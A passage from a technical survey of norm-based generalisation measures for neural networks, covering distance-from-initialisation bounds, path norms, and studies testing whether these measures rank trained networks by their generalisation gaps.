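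When we measure weights from their starting point, the result is no longer invariant to rescaling. If we multiply unit 1's trained incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its capacity becomes 21 and its impact 0.3, so the product rises from 3 to 6.3 although the network computes the same function. The product would stay at 3 only if we rescaled the initial weights too.

### Adding up the units one at a time

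Take all the two-layer networks with c outputs whose units stay within given limits α_i and β_i. For this class, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the margin charge defined in the first section has Rademacher complexity of at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2c}+2}{\gamma\,n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\Big(\beta_i\,\|X\|_F+\|u_i^0X\|\Big)$$

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the n training inputs, and ‖u_i⁰X‖ is the square root of the summed squares of what unit i computes from them at the start, before its ReLU. The part with β_i comes from the movement of the hidden units. The other part comes from what the output layer can do with the random hidden units it was given.

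Earlier proofs treated each layer as a block and used only how much it can stretch its input, ignoring that the output is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If we change the incoming weights of unit i, the output changes by at most α_i times the change in u_i·x. The contraction lemma can therefore remove the ReLUs unit by unit, which leaves h linear functions. Each unit's initial weights don't depend on the random signs, so only the change from those weights can adapt to them. Agreement with the signs is largest when the weights move the full distance β_i towards the signed sum of the inputs, where it is about β_i‖X‖_F.

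On CIFAR-10, both α_i and β_i fell faster than 1/√h. Their product therefore falls faster than 1/h, so the sum of the h products also falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖V‖_F‖U − U₀‖_F, the norm of the output layer times the hidden layer's distance from initialisation.

No bound for the class as defined can replace the sum of α_iβ_i with anything much smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for networks with one output, hidden weights that start at zero, and as many inputs as hidden units. Their data set contains n/h copies of each input with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each copy receives a random sign, and the signs for a given input have a positive or negative sum. Because of the ReLUs, the network can respond to the inputs whose signs have a positive sum and output zero for the others. A linear network cannot do this,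 and the lower bound is √h times larger than the earlier one, which used only the spectral norms. However, the bound describes a worst case, and natural images are far from orthogonal to one another.

### Six measures, ten widths

The table gives the main term of each bound, leaving out logarithms and treating the margin and the number of classes as constants. Each term is multiplied by the size of the inputs and divided by √n. The subscript 2 stands for the spectral norm, and the subscript 1,2 for the sum of the lengths of the rows, with one row per unit.

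| Measure | Main term | Source of growth with h |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | √(dh) | the number of weights |
| Largest sum of absolute weights into a unit, multiplied over the layers | ‖U‖_∞,1 ‖V‖_∞,1 | the sum over h outgoing weights |
| Product of Frobenius norms | ‖U‖_F ‖V‖_F | the random start |
| Spectral norms with summed movement | ‖U‖₂ ‖V − V₀‖₁,₂ + ‖U − U₀‖₁,₂ ‖V‖₂ | the sum over h movements |
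| Spectral norms with Frobenius distance | ‖U‖₂ ‖V − V₀‖_F + √h ‖U − U₀‖_F ‖V‖₂ | the factor √h |
| Unit-wise measure | ‖U₀‖₂ ‖V‖_F + ‖U − U₀‖_F ‖V‖_F + √h | the added √h |

Two of the older measures use the distance from initialisation and still grow with width. When all h units move equally far, the sum of their movements is √h times the Frobenius distance. If 1,024 units each move by 0.01, the Frobenius distance is 0.32 and the sum is 10.24. Neyshabur and colleagues found that this sum was the main reason the bound containing it rose.

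They computed all six bounds for networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units, doubling the width each time, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They set γ so that 5 per cent of the training examples had a smaller margin. The older norm-based bounds fell over the smaller networks and then rose significantly, while the unit-wise bound kept falling up to about 100 million weights. The layer norms and distances behaved similarly on MNIST. Dividing the margins by the measure also gave distributions that separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

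The values are far too large to guarantee anything. On CIFAR-10, the unit-wise bound is smaller than the VC bound only for networks with more than 1,024 units. A network with 1,024 units has 3.2 million weights, or 63 for each training image. Neyshabur and colleagues argue that the bound is still useful for comparing networks of different sizes.

### The added term

A guarantee for every trained network has to cover many possible values of the limits α_i and β_i. There are 2h of these limits, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with h, and its logarithm adds a term of order √(h/n) to the bound. With 50,000 examples and 65,536 hidden units, √(h/n) is 1.14.

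With its constants, the added term is about 3√(5h/n), or 7.7 at that width. It exceeds 1 from about 1,100 units, which alone makes the guarantee vacuous at five of the ten widths in the experiments. Neyshabur and colleagues describe the term as small in the range they studied, but it is 5.4 at 32,768 units, so it can be small only relative to a larger first term.

They also proved a variant that removes it. The variant replaces the Frobenius norms, which are root sums of squares over the units, with p-norms where p = ln h. With p this large, the norm depends almost entirely on the largest unit, so the proof has far fewer combinations to cover. At 65,536 units, the added term falls from 7.7 to less than 0.1.

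The trade-off is a larger first term. Its constant rises from 3√2 to 4e², about a factor of seven, and the measure now depends on how evenly the movement is spread across units. The new norm equals the Frobenius distance if all units move equally far, but is 94 times as large if only one of 65,536 units moves. The same penalty for uneven movement applies separately to the outgoing weights.

The variant does not remove another source of growth in the bound, the random hidden units. Under the standard recipe of the previous section, each hidden unit computes a sum with an average square of 2 at the start, so the vector of h sums has length √(2h). The norm of the output weights does not depend on h, so the product of this norm and that length grows as √h. It will eventually dominate the bound unless training shrinks the output weights in proportion to 1/√h. Neyshabur and colleagues show that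 this part of the bound is also unavoidable for their class, because the output layer can combine the h random features in any way its norm allows, even if no hidden unit moves from its starting weights.

### Wide networks move less, whatever the labels

Leaving aside the size of the bound, the decrease in distance would be good evidence that the bound's fall explains the fall in test error if it occurred only where wider networks generalise better. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance in networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using true, partly corrupted and fully random labels. In all cases it mostly stayed constant or fell as width increased, with at most a slight, logarithmic rise in very wide networks. But with fully random labels, test error is at chance level at every width, so there is no improvement for a falling distance to explain.

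At a fixed width, the distance grew with the share of corrupted labels, and it grew more steeply when the training set was larger. In the kernel limit with fixed output weights, the distance is about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), the label-dependent quantity in the guarantee of Arora and colleagues.

Movement can shrink with width for any labels. The gradient of the network's output with respect to a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's own output, so a gradient step on the output layer changes the network's output in proportion to the sum of the squared unit outputs, which is of order h. A wider network therefore needs fewer steps of the same size to change its predictions by a given amount, and its hidden units have less time to move. This is consistent with the 2018 experiments, where wider networks trained at the same learning rate needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same training loss.

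Neyshabur and colleagues offer a related intuition that a very wide random layer already contains nearly every useful feature, so training only has to pick out the right ones. Small changes to the weights would then be enough, but this doesn't show that small changes cause low test error. Width could reduce both independently, as it does for the measure 1/h in the first section. They say only that their bound "could potentially explain" the improvement, and they don't analyse why training finds networks of low complexity. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also leaves open why training keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalisation.

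Another difficulty is that the distance from the starting point grows with the training-set size, n. Nagarajan and Kolter found that, with clean labels, it increased roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4. A bound proportional to this distance divided by √n therefore falls only as n^(−0.25) to n^(−0.1). At the slower rate, halving the bound would take about a thousand times as much data.

### A path norm measured from the start

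For two-layer networks, Lei and Xie removed the added √h without changing to a norm dominated by the largest unit. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* defines the measure

$$\kappa=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{c}|v_{ki}|\,\|u_i-u_i^0\|$$

where v_ki is the weight from hidden unit i to output k. With one output, κ is exactly the sum of α_iβ_i from the 2018 bound, or 3.5 in the small example. It is at most √c times ‖V‖_F‖U − U₀‖_F and can be much smaller. If all h output weights are equal and only one unit moves, κ is smaller by a factor of √h.

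For a loss that changes no faster than the network's outputs, they proved that the gap between test and training loss is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{\|V\|_F}{n}\Big(c\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\,u_i^0\cdot x_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\;\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|_F}{n}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The improvement comes from limiting totals across units instead of limiting each unit separately. The proof then has to cover possible values of only three numbers, ‖U − U₀‖_F, ‖V‖_F and κ, however wide the network is. But it can no longer treat each unit's limit as given, so it has to bound the agreement with random signs over every way the total movement could be divided among the units.

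The proof works much like the path-1 proof. Dividing each unit's contribution by the distance it moved turns the total into κ times a weighted average, and that average is no larger than the value for the best single unit. Because each unit has its own starting point, choosing the best of h units adds a factor of about √(ln h), which the path-1 proof avoided because all its units had the same options. Dividing by the distance is a problem for units that have hardly moved, so the proof bounds these separately. It sorts the rest into groups by distance, with the upper limit doubling from one group to the next. Since this argument never rescales a unit, it works for smooth activation functions as well as for ReLUs.

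Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound for random starting weights, a case the 2018 lower bound did not cover. For networks with one output and limits on ‖V‖_F and ‖U − U₀‖_F, the new lower bound matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, provided the limit on ‖U − U₀‖_F is greater than the length of the hidden layer's shortest initial weight vector.

### What a bound below 1 covers

They tested the bound on telling 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 training images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). Widths ran from 64 hidden units to 131,072 on CIFAR-10 and 262,144 on MNIST, where the widest network has more than 200 million weights. They used five random starts. Over this range, κ was insensitive to width and much smaller than the standard path norm. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they computed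 did.

This is a large improvement on the 2018 values, but "non-vacuous" here means only that the bound on the gap is below 1. The bound on test error is this bound plus the training loss, which counts every correct prediction with a margin below 1 as part of an error. The sum can exceed 1 even when the bound on the gap does not. When the two classes are about equally common, guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, so a guarantee that the error is at most 80 per cent would not show that the network does better than guessing.

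The exact formula also contains κ + 1 instead of κ, and with δ = 0.01 it cannot fall below about 0.12 on the MNIST task or 0.14 on the CIFAR-10 task, even for a network whose weights have not moved from their starting point. The MNIST bound is below 1 only if κ is less than about 12.

Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Stopping early keeps κ small, so the experiments do not show whether the bound would stay below 1 for networks that fit every training example. Those are the networks whose generalisation is puzzling.

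The part of the bound that comes from the random hidden units can still grow with width. Lei and Xie state that the size of the initial hidden layer's response does not increase with width under Kaiming initialisation, which sets each weight's variance to 2 divided by a number of connections. This is true if that number is h, the connections out of each input, but the response grows as √h if it is d, the connections into each hidden unit. In the second case, with output weights of total length 1, this part would contribute 0.009 to the MNIST bound at 64 hidden units and 0.56 at 262,144.

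For shallow networks, κ has a valid guarantee and, in these experiments, stays bounded as width grows. But it is nearly flat, so it cannot explain why test error keeps falling.

### Deeper networks

No comparable result exists for deep networks outside the kernel limit. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a bound that does not depend on width, up to logarithms, for deep networks without ReLUs. If the weights stay within distance r of their initial values, the Rademacher complexity is of order

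$$\frac{(L+1)\,C^{L+1}\,(r+1)^{L+1}}{\sqrt n}$$

times the length of the longest input, where C grows at most logarithmically. The proof relies on the fact that the spectral norms of the random starting matrices stay bounded as they widen. Even if the same bound held with ReLUs, it would not explain their own experiments. With four hidden layers the distance enters to the fifth power, so at the growth rates they measured the bound would eventually increase with more training data, roughly as n^0.75 to n^1.5.

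Neyshabur and colleagues point out that, for ReLU networks, measuring distance from initialisation instead of from zero tightens an existing bound by a factor of √h, but the bound still depends on width. They also describe earlier work by Dziugaite and Roy, who trained a network to minimise a bound based on the distance from initialisation and obtained a non-vacuous guarantee for it. However, they note that this bound increases with network size.

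*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) bounds the Rademacher complexity of deep ReLU networks near their initial weights with no explicit dependence on depth. Earlier bounds usually had a factor exponential in depth. The new bound applies only to very wide networks in the kernel regime, and it is an open question whether a similar bound holds when the width grows only as a power of ln n.

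## Do the measures order trained networks as their generalisation gaps do?

A measure with a vacuous guarantee can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly. To test this, researchers train many networks, compute the measure and the generalisation gap for each, and check whether lower values go with smaller gaps. The result depends heavily on how the networks differ. The same measure can rank networks of different depth almost perfectly but do little better than chance on networks of different width.

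### Varying only the width

The early tests varied one factor at a time. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment with two-layer networks of increasing width on MNIST. They computed four norms for each network and divided them by a margin that 95 per cent of the training examples exceeded. Test error again kept falling beyond 32 hidden units, so a good measure should have fallen too. All four measures fell as width increased to 128 units. In wider networks, the path-1 norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose, and the product of spectral norms rose somewhat once width passed 512 units.

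The path-2 norm did better, but Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that it also could not explain the fall in test error once they included the width factor from its guarantee.

They also tested sharpness, the opposite of flatness. PAC-Bayes guarantees, which apply to networks with random noise in their weights, combine sharpness with the size of the weights relative to the noise. This combination also fell as networks grew to 128 units, but it did not follow test error in wider networks. The unit-wise bound from the 2018 experiments, by contrast, kept falling.

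Even 1/h correctly orders networks that differ only in width, so ordering them correctly is only weak evidence for a measure, but failing to do so can be strong evidence against it.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared networks of the same size. They trained a VGG network, a deep convolutional architecture, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and a varying number of extra images with random labels. Every network fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. The norms rose too, so they ordered the networks correctly, while sharpness alone did poorly. When they trained the network on either true or random labels, all four norms were higher with random labels. The difference grew with the number of images, most clearly for the path-2 norm and the product of Frobenius norms.

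These results show that norms vary with how much a network has to memorise. Jiang and colleagues object that random labels change the data artificially, so a measure could pass such a test and still fail to rank networks by generalisation gap when they differ only in ordinary training choices.

### The Fisher-Rao norm on test data

The main experiments supporting the Fisher-Rao norm also varied width and label noise. Liang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, using two hidden layers of 200 to 1,000 units each. The norm stayed about constant or fell as the networks widened. With true labels, its empirical version fell together with the generalisation gap, and Liang and colleagues report that the two still moved together when they randomised some labels.

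They also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on fully random ones. These values come from training with the natural gradient, which uses the Fisher matrix to adjust each step, and ordinary gradient descent gave similar results:

| Measure | True labels | Random labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao norm, model version | 1.61 | 2.12 | 0.76 |
| Fisher-Rao norm, empirical version | 22.68 | 35.98 | 0.63 |
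| Spectral norm | 136.67 | 205.56 | 0.66 |

The empirical version responds most strongly, but it alone uses the test labels and so already contains the test error. For confident networks, it is roughly proportional to the typical shortfall on a wrong prediction (the highest score minus the labelled class's score) times the square root of the test error.

If the typical shortfall were the same for both networks, a ratio of 0.63 between the norms would mean a ratio of 0.40 between the test errors. The test error with random labels is 90 per cent, because a guess among ten classes is right one time in ten, so the error with true labels would be about 36 per cent. A difference in test error could therefore account for the whole difference in the norm between true and random labels, and likewise for the norm's fall with width.

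The model version of the Fisher-Rao norm uses the test images but not their labels, so it is fairer evidence than the version that contains the labels. It was 32 per cent higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels. The spectral norm, an older measure, was 50 per cent higher and needs no test images, so it separated the two kinds of network better than the model version did. The Fisher-Rao norm also stays flat as width grows, but this shows only that it is bounded, not that it orders networks by their generalisation gaps.

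### Seven training choices

Jiang and colleagues varied seven training choices together so that no single one could produce the whole correlation between a measure and the generalisation gap. They varied width, depth, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, the optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each choice had three options, and they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three layers, with 192, 384 or 768 channels (the convolutional counterpart of hidden units) per layer.

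Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01. If they had instead trained every network for a fixed number of passes through the data, some would have fitted it more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They discarded the networks that did not reach 0.01, which were fewer than 5 per cent of the total.

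To score a measure on width, they divided the networks into groups of three that differ only in width, computed Kendall's τ within each group and averaged the results. They did the same for the other choices. Ignoring ties, a measure that scores τ orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so a score of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of the pairs are in the right order. The overall score uses every pair of networks.

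| Measure | Width | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.178 | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.373 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.177 | −0.553 | 0.240 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.218 | −0.909 | −0.722 | −0.724 | −0.559 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.166 | 0.526 | −0.718 | −0.833 | −0.263 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.269 | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.484 |
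| Number of parameters | −0.171 | −0.909 | 0 | 0 | −0.175 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.360 | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.714 |

For reference, the last row shows how well we could rank the networks if we knew each one's gap with a random error of about two percentage points.

Width had little effect on the gap in these networks. Parameter count always rises with width, so its score of −0.171 means the wider network had the smaller gap in only 59 per cent of pairs. Even the noisy version of the true gap ordered only 68 per cent of pairs correctly, which suggests that most differences were no more than a point or two.

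On CIFAR-10, a measure that always fell with width h, such as 1/h, would score 0.171. The path norm scored 0.178 and the Fisher-Rao norm 0.177, so neither did noticeably better than 1/h, and both scores could be due just to the norms falling as the networks widened. On SVHN, 1/h scored only 0.048 and the path norm 0.061. Of the measures in the table, only sharpness did clearly better than 1/h, scoring 0.269 on CIFAR-10 and 0.268 on SVHN.

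The distance from initialisation scored −0.166 on width, almost the same score as the number of parameters. This suggests that the distance nearly always rose with width, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter found that it mostly stayed constant or fell in fully connected networks. The convolutional layers, the choice of optimisers or the stopping rule could explain the difference, but these experiments do not separate their effects.

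### How much of the overall score is depth?

The path norm has one of the better overall scores, 0.373, but most of it comes from depth. The deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95 per cent of pairs, and the path norm ordered networks of different depth almost perfectly. Ranking the networks by depth alone would score 0.362 overall. On SVHN, the deeper network always had the smaller gap, and depth alone scores 0.62, more than the path norm (0.56) or relative sharpness (0.57).

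Two versions of the same norm show how much the overall score can depend on depth. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms scored −0.297 overall. Jiang and colleagues also computed a version that takes a root of the product, so that extra layers no longer multiply it, and then multiplies the root by the number of layers. The two versions order networks of equal depth identically, and both scored −0.101 on width. But on depth the first version scored −0.909 and the second 0.913. The second version's overall score was 0.418, higher than the path norm's, even though it ordered networks of different width worse than chance.

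Jiang and colleagues also tested for such effects by calculating how much a measure reduces our uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap when we know up to two of the seven training choices. They used the choices that left the measure least informative. The path norm removed 2.4 per cent of the uncertainty, the Fisher-Rao norm 0.1 per cent and relative sharpness 5.4 per cent, while the noisy version of the true gap removed 16.4 per cent. The product of spectral norms removed 4.2 per cent, more than the path norm, because the calculation gives a measure that reliably orders networks wrongly the same score as one that reliably orders them correctly.

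### Why many norms have negative scores

The product of spectral norms gave the wrong order more often than not for each of the seven choices. For depth, this is largely because the product has one factor for each layer of weights, while the deepest networks had the smallest generalisation gaps. The networks had 7, 13 or 25 layers of weights. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product would be 128 for the shallowest networks and about 34 million for the deepest.

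Depth cannot explain the negative scores for dropout and learning rate, because those comparisons keep the architecture fixed. More dropout almost always reduced the gap, and higher learning rates usually did. The distance from initialisation and the product of spectral norms both have strongly negative scores for these two choices, so they must mostly have risen when the gap fell. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout itself may partly cause the norms to grow. Higher learning rates produce larger steps, which can move the weights further from their initial values.

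This conflicts with the idea that solutions closer to initialisation generalise better. Jiang and colleagues considered whether weight decay might be the cause, since it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. But the correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay. The distance from initialisation grows with the share of random labels, as the previous section described, so it reflects how hard the labels are to fit, but among networks trained on the same labels it seems to reflect mainly how they were trained.

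The Frobenius norm of all the weights, which measures them from zero, did slightly better than their distance from initialisation, scoring 0.073 overall against −0.263. The two were about equally poor on width.

### The Fisher-Rao norm without test data

Jiang and colleagues require that a measure not use held-out data, which removes the problem with the earlier Fisher-Rao experiments. Under this condition, the Fisher-Rao norm's overall score was 0.078. The training loss scored 0.149, even though the stopping rule was meant to equalise it across the networks and left only small differences.

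The stopping rule may be part of the reason. For a given depth, the norm on the training data depends only on the outputs and the loss, so it differs little between networks stopped at nearly the same training loss. The norm's negative score on depth probably comes at least partly from its factor of L+1, which rises with depth while the gap falls. Liang and colleagues found that the norm was essentially constant across depths once they divided it by L+1. Dividing might therefore remove the negative score, but would not by itself make the norm order networks of different depths correctly.

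### Sharpness relative to weight size

The most successful measure in the table is a form of sharpness, 1/α′. Here α′ is the largest fraction by which the weights can change, each in proportion to its own size and in the worst direction, before the training error reaches 10 per cent. The measure is therefore high when small changes are enough to raise the error that far.

Sharpness had done poorly in the 2017 experiments, where smaller networks trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels. The version used there allowed each weight w to change by up to 0.0005(|w| + 1), so even a very small weight could change by 0.0005. When the allowed change is strictly proportional to the weight, rescaling a hidden unit's weights rescales their allowed changes by the same factors, which cancel as they do in a path norm.

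Averaged over the seven choices, relative sharpness scored 0.516, slightly more than the noisy version of the true gap (0.487). But when all the networks were compared at once, it scored 0.484, against 0.714 for the noisy gap. It scored only 0.148 on dropout, where the simple rule that more dropout is better scored 0.969.

### Averages and worst cases

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that we should judge a measure by its worst result over a range of conditions, because a good average can hide complete failures. Suppose a measure orders networks correctly in 90 of 100 experiments and in reverse in the other ten. On average it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but a theory based on it would be false in those ten experiments.

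The 24 measures that failed this test include the path norm but not the Fisher-Rao norm. Each comparison uses two sets of training conditions that differ in one respect, with ten random starts for each, giving 100 pairs of networks. The sign error is the weighted share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, so random guessing scores 0.5 and ordering every pair wrongly scores 1. The study ranked about 1.6 million pairs in total.

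The effect of changing width was among the hardest to predict. The networks had between 200 and 400 channels per layer, and the gap barely changed over this range. With 10,000 test images, a small difference between two networks may be due to chance, so the analysis discards pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons had enough pairs left. In these, every measure's worst sign error was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, most measures also did poorly on average, but the path norm, with or without division by the margin, was among the few that did better.

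Jiang and colleagues did not filter out small differences in the generalisation gap, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* shows that including them generally raises the average sign error. Some of the low scores for width in the table may therefore reflect noise in the measured gaps rather than faults in the measures, but noise cannot explain a consistently negative score.

This study uses the path-2 norm without its width factor. That version of the norm falls even when a network is widened only by copying its units, so its relative success on width is weak evidence that it captures why wider networks do better.

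The results for the other changes were very different:

- **Amount of training data.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap. The study divides every measure by √n, so with four times as much data a measure gives the right order unless the norm in it more than doubles. Some products of Frobenius norms grew even faster than that, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than a coin flip on average, although the path norm had ordered depth almost perfectly in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. On SVHN, it gave the right order in every depth comparison.
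- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, relative sharpness had done best on learning rate, and several norms had strongly negative scores.

Most of the networks in the first study used dropout, while those in the second used neither dropout nor weight decay and were all trained with the same optimiser. The second study's smaller networks also overfitted heavily on CIFAR-10. The path norm's excellent score on depth therefore depends on the data set and on how the networks are trained, so it is not a general property of the norm.

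A worst case over so many comparisons may be too strict a test, because a single unusual combination of training choices can make a measure fail. The study also reports a milder test, in which each comparison fixes only the two values that change, such as depths of two and three blocks, and averages over everything else. In this test, the worst sign error of the path norm divided by the margin was well below 1. Its complete failures therefore occur under particular combinations of conditions and partly disappear in the average. The milder test may be more relevant to someone choosing between two training methods. But the failures matter for a claim that the path norm explains generalisation, because the explanation should hold under those conditions too.

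Ranking is also easier than predicting the size of the gap. The study fitted a straight line from each measure to the gap, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error over 1,000 sets of training conditions. Many measures predicted the gap better than a constant did, and those based on the path norm were among the best. The path norm therefore contains some information about generalisation, though it does not reliably predict the effect of a particular change.

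### Corrupted and perturbed images

A more recent benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the rankings still hold when the test images differ from the training images. Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test set, one of corrupted images and one of sequences of gradually perturbed images. The classes stay the same, and the gap is the difference between accuracy on the training images and on the altered ones. Nakai and colleagues computed every measure from the original data before looking at any results on the altered images, so the test labels could not influence the measures as they had in the first Fisher-Rao experiments.

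Sharpness measures did best, and many of them had positive rank correlations with both the ordinary gap and the gap on altered images. The results for measures based on norms and margins were mixed. Some measures that predicted the ordinary gap poorly, such as those based on the variability of the gradients, did better on altered images, but the results varied with the architecture. For example, measures of whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy had an average correlation of 0.355 with the gap on corrupted images in one architecture, but only 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two.

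The benchmark confirms that a measure can order networks well on average and still misorder them when a particular training choice varies. In the architecture that Jiang and colleagues had also used, many measures did no better than chance on corrupted images when the networks differed in learning rate, but they were more reliable when the networks differed in weight decay. The results for learning rate differed across all three studies, so a measure's success at ordering networks that differ in learning rate in one set of experiments is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

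The benchmark does not test path norms in the sense used here. For its convolutional networks, the measure labelled "path norm" is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. This sum equals the logarithm of the Frobenius product, which changes when we rescale a hidden unit. The mixed results for norms are therefore not evidence for or against the path norm's earlier scores.

Nakai and colleagues also asked whether the measures are useful for choosing a network. In each of 26 sets of trained networks, every measure selected the network that it ranked best. They then scored the selection from 0, for the network with the smallest gap on altered images, to 1, for the one with the largest:

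| Selection by | Average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from initialisation | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out original images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

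The measure with the best score includes the distance from initialisation as a factor, but it did only slightly better than a sharpness measure without that factor, and the two measures use different kinds of perturbation, so the result gives little reason to revive the distance as a predictor. The intervals of the leading measures overlap with that of held-out accuracy, which is easier to compute and needs no theory of generalisation. Nakai and colleagues describe the ranking as exploratory, partly because they included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01 and had not fixed that limit in advance.

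## If a norm is changed, does test error follow?

Ranking studies compare networks that already differ, so a norm can correlate with the generalisation gap because some training choice affects both. A more direct test is to change the norm and see whether test error changes too. In some experiments, researchers alter training so that the norm changes but the error hardly does. In others, they train networks to keep the norm small and check whether these networks generalise better.

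### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. The optimisers were SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their path norm is the path-2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of training images. It has no width factor, but that makes no difference here because the architecture stays the same.

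With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and showed no steady trend. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Dividing by √n accounts for only a 22-fold fall over this range. Test error changed little between the three settings, and dividing the norm by the margin did not remove the differences in the norm.

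The norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image. At a learning rate of 0.01, it slowly declined with SGD but kept rising with Adam, from about 10⁻² early in training to about 1. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps increasing the size of the outputs after the network has fitted the training data. Larger outputs cannot fully explain the rise, because they would increase the norm and the margin by the same factor, and the norm divided by the margin rose too.

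A measure with these faults could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly whenever the training method stayed the same. Zhang and Louis tested this by randomising a growing share of the labels in a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the labels became noisier, although test error rose. At a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm rose instead. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate also reversed the path norm's trend.

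They also trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images, first as they were and then with the pixels scrambled at random, which destroys almost everything a network could learn:

| Optimiser and stopping rule | Path norm, original | Test error | Path norm, scrambled | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best loss | 2,980 | 2.2% | 117 | 46.0% |
| SGD, best accuracy | 2,973 | 2.5% | 67 | 46.0% |
| Adam, best loss | 0.173 | 1.6% | 0.081 | 43.7% |
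| Adam, best accuracy | 0.022 | 1.4% | 0.084 | 43.7% |

In three of the four settings, the path norm was lower for the network that had learned almost nothing. The path norm did better with a fully connected network, where it was higher for scrambled images in all four settings.

### An instability score

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis take pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. For each pair they calculate the absolute difference between the logarithms of the measure's two values, and the score is the median over all pairs. A score of 0.69, or ln 2, means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that are about equally accurate. They used two data sets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random starts. These are the median scores over the six combinations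 of data set and architecture:

| Measure | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to the weights | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, the same noise for all weights | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm divided by the margin | 0.945 | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
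| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 10²⁸ |

A second score subtracts the typical gap between networks that differ only in their random start. This score is about 1.2 for the path norm, so most of the variation comes from the training settings rather than chance.

The typical factor of 2.9 is far smaller than the million-fold changes in the first experiment. Even for ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, the factor is only 4.8. All the networks used for the scores stopped training when they reached perfect training accuracy or a low training loss, but those in the first experiment did not stop early, so the largest changes are extreme cases.

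The scores are also hard to compare between measures. Taking the square root of a measure halves its score without changing how it ranks networks. The enormous score for the product of spectral norms mostly reflects the number of layers, since a factor of three in each of 50 layers gives a factor of about 10²⁴ overall. A fairer score would divide the variation among equally accurate networks by the variation among networks in general. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone is not enough, since the parameter count has a perfect score but is a poor measure.

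### Two training schedules for one function

Zhang and Louis use an exact construction to show, in one case, that a difference in norm does not reflect a difference in the function computed. Similar test errors alone could not show this, because two networks can have similar errors and still compute different functions.

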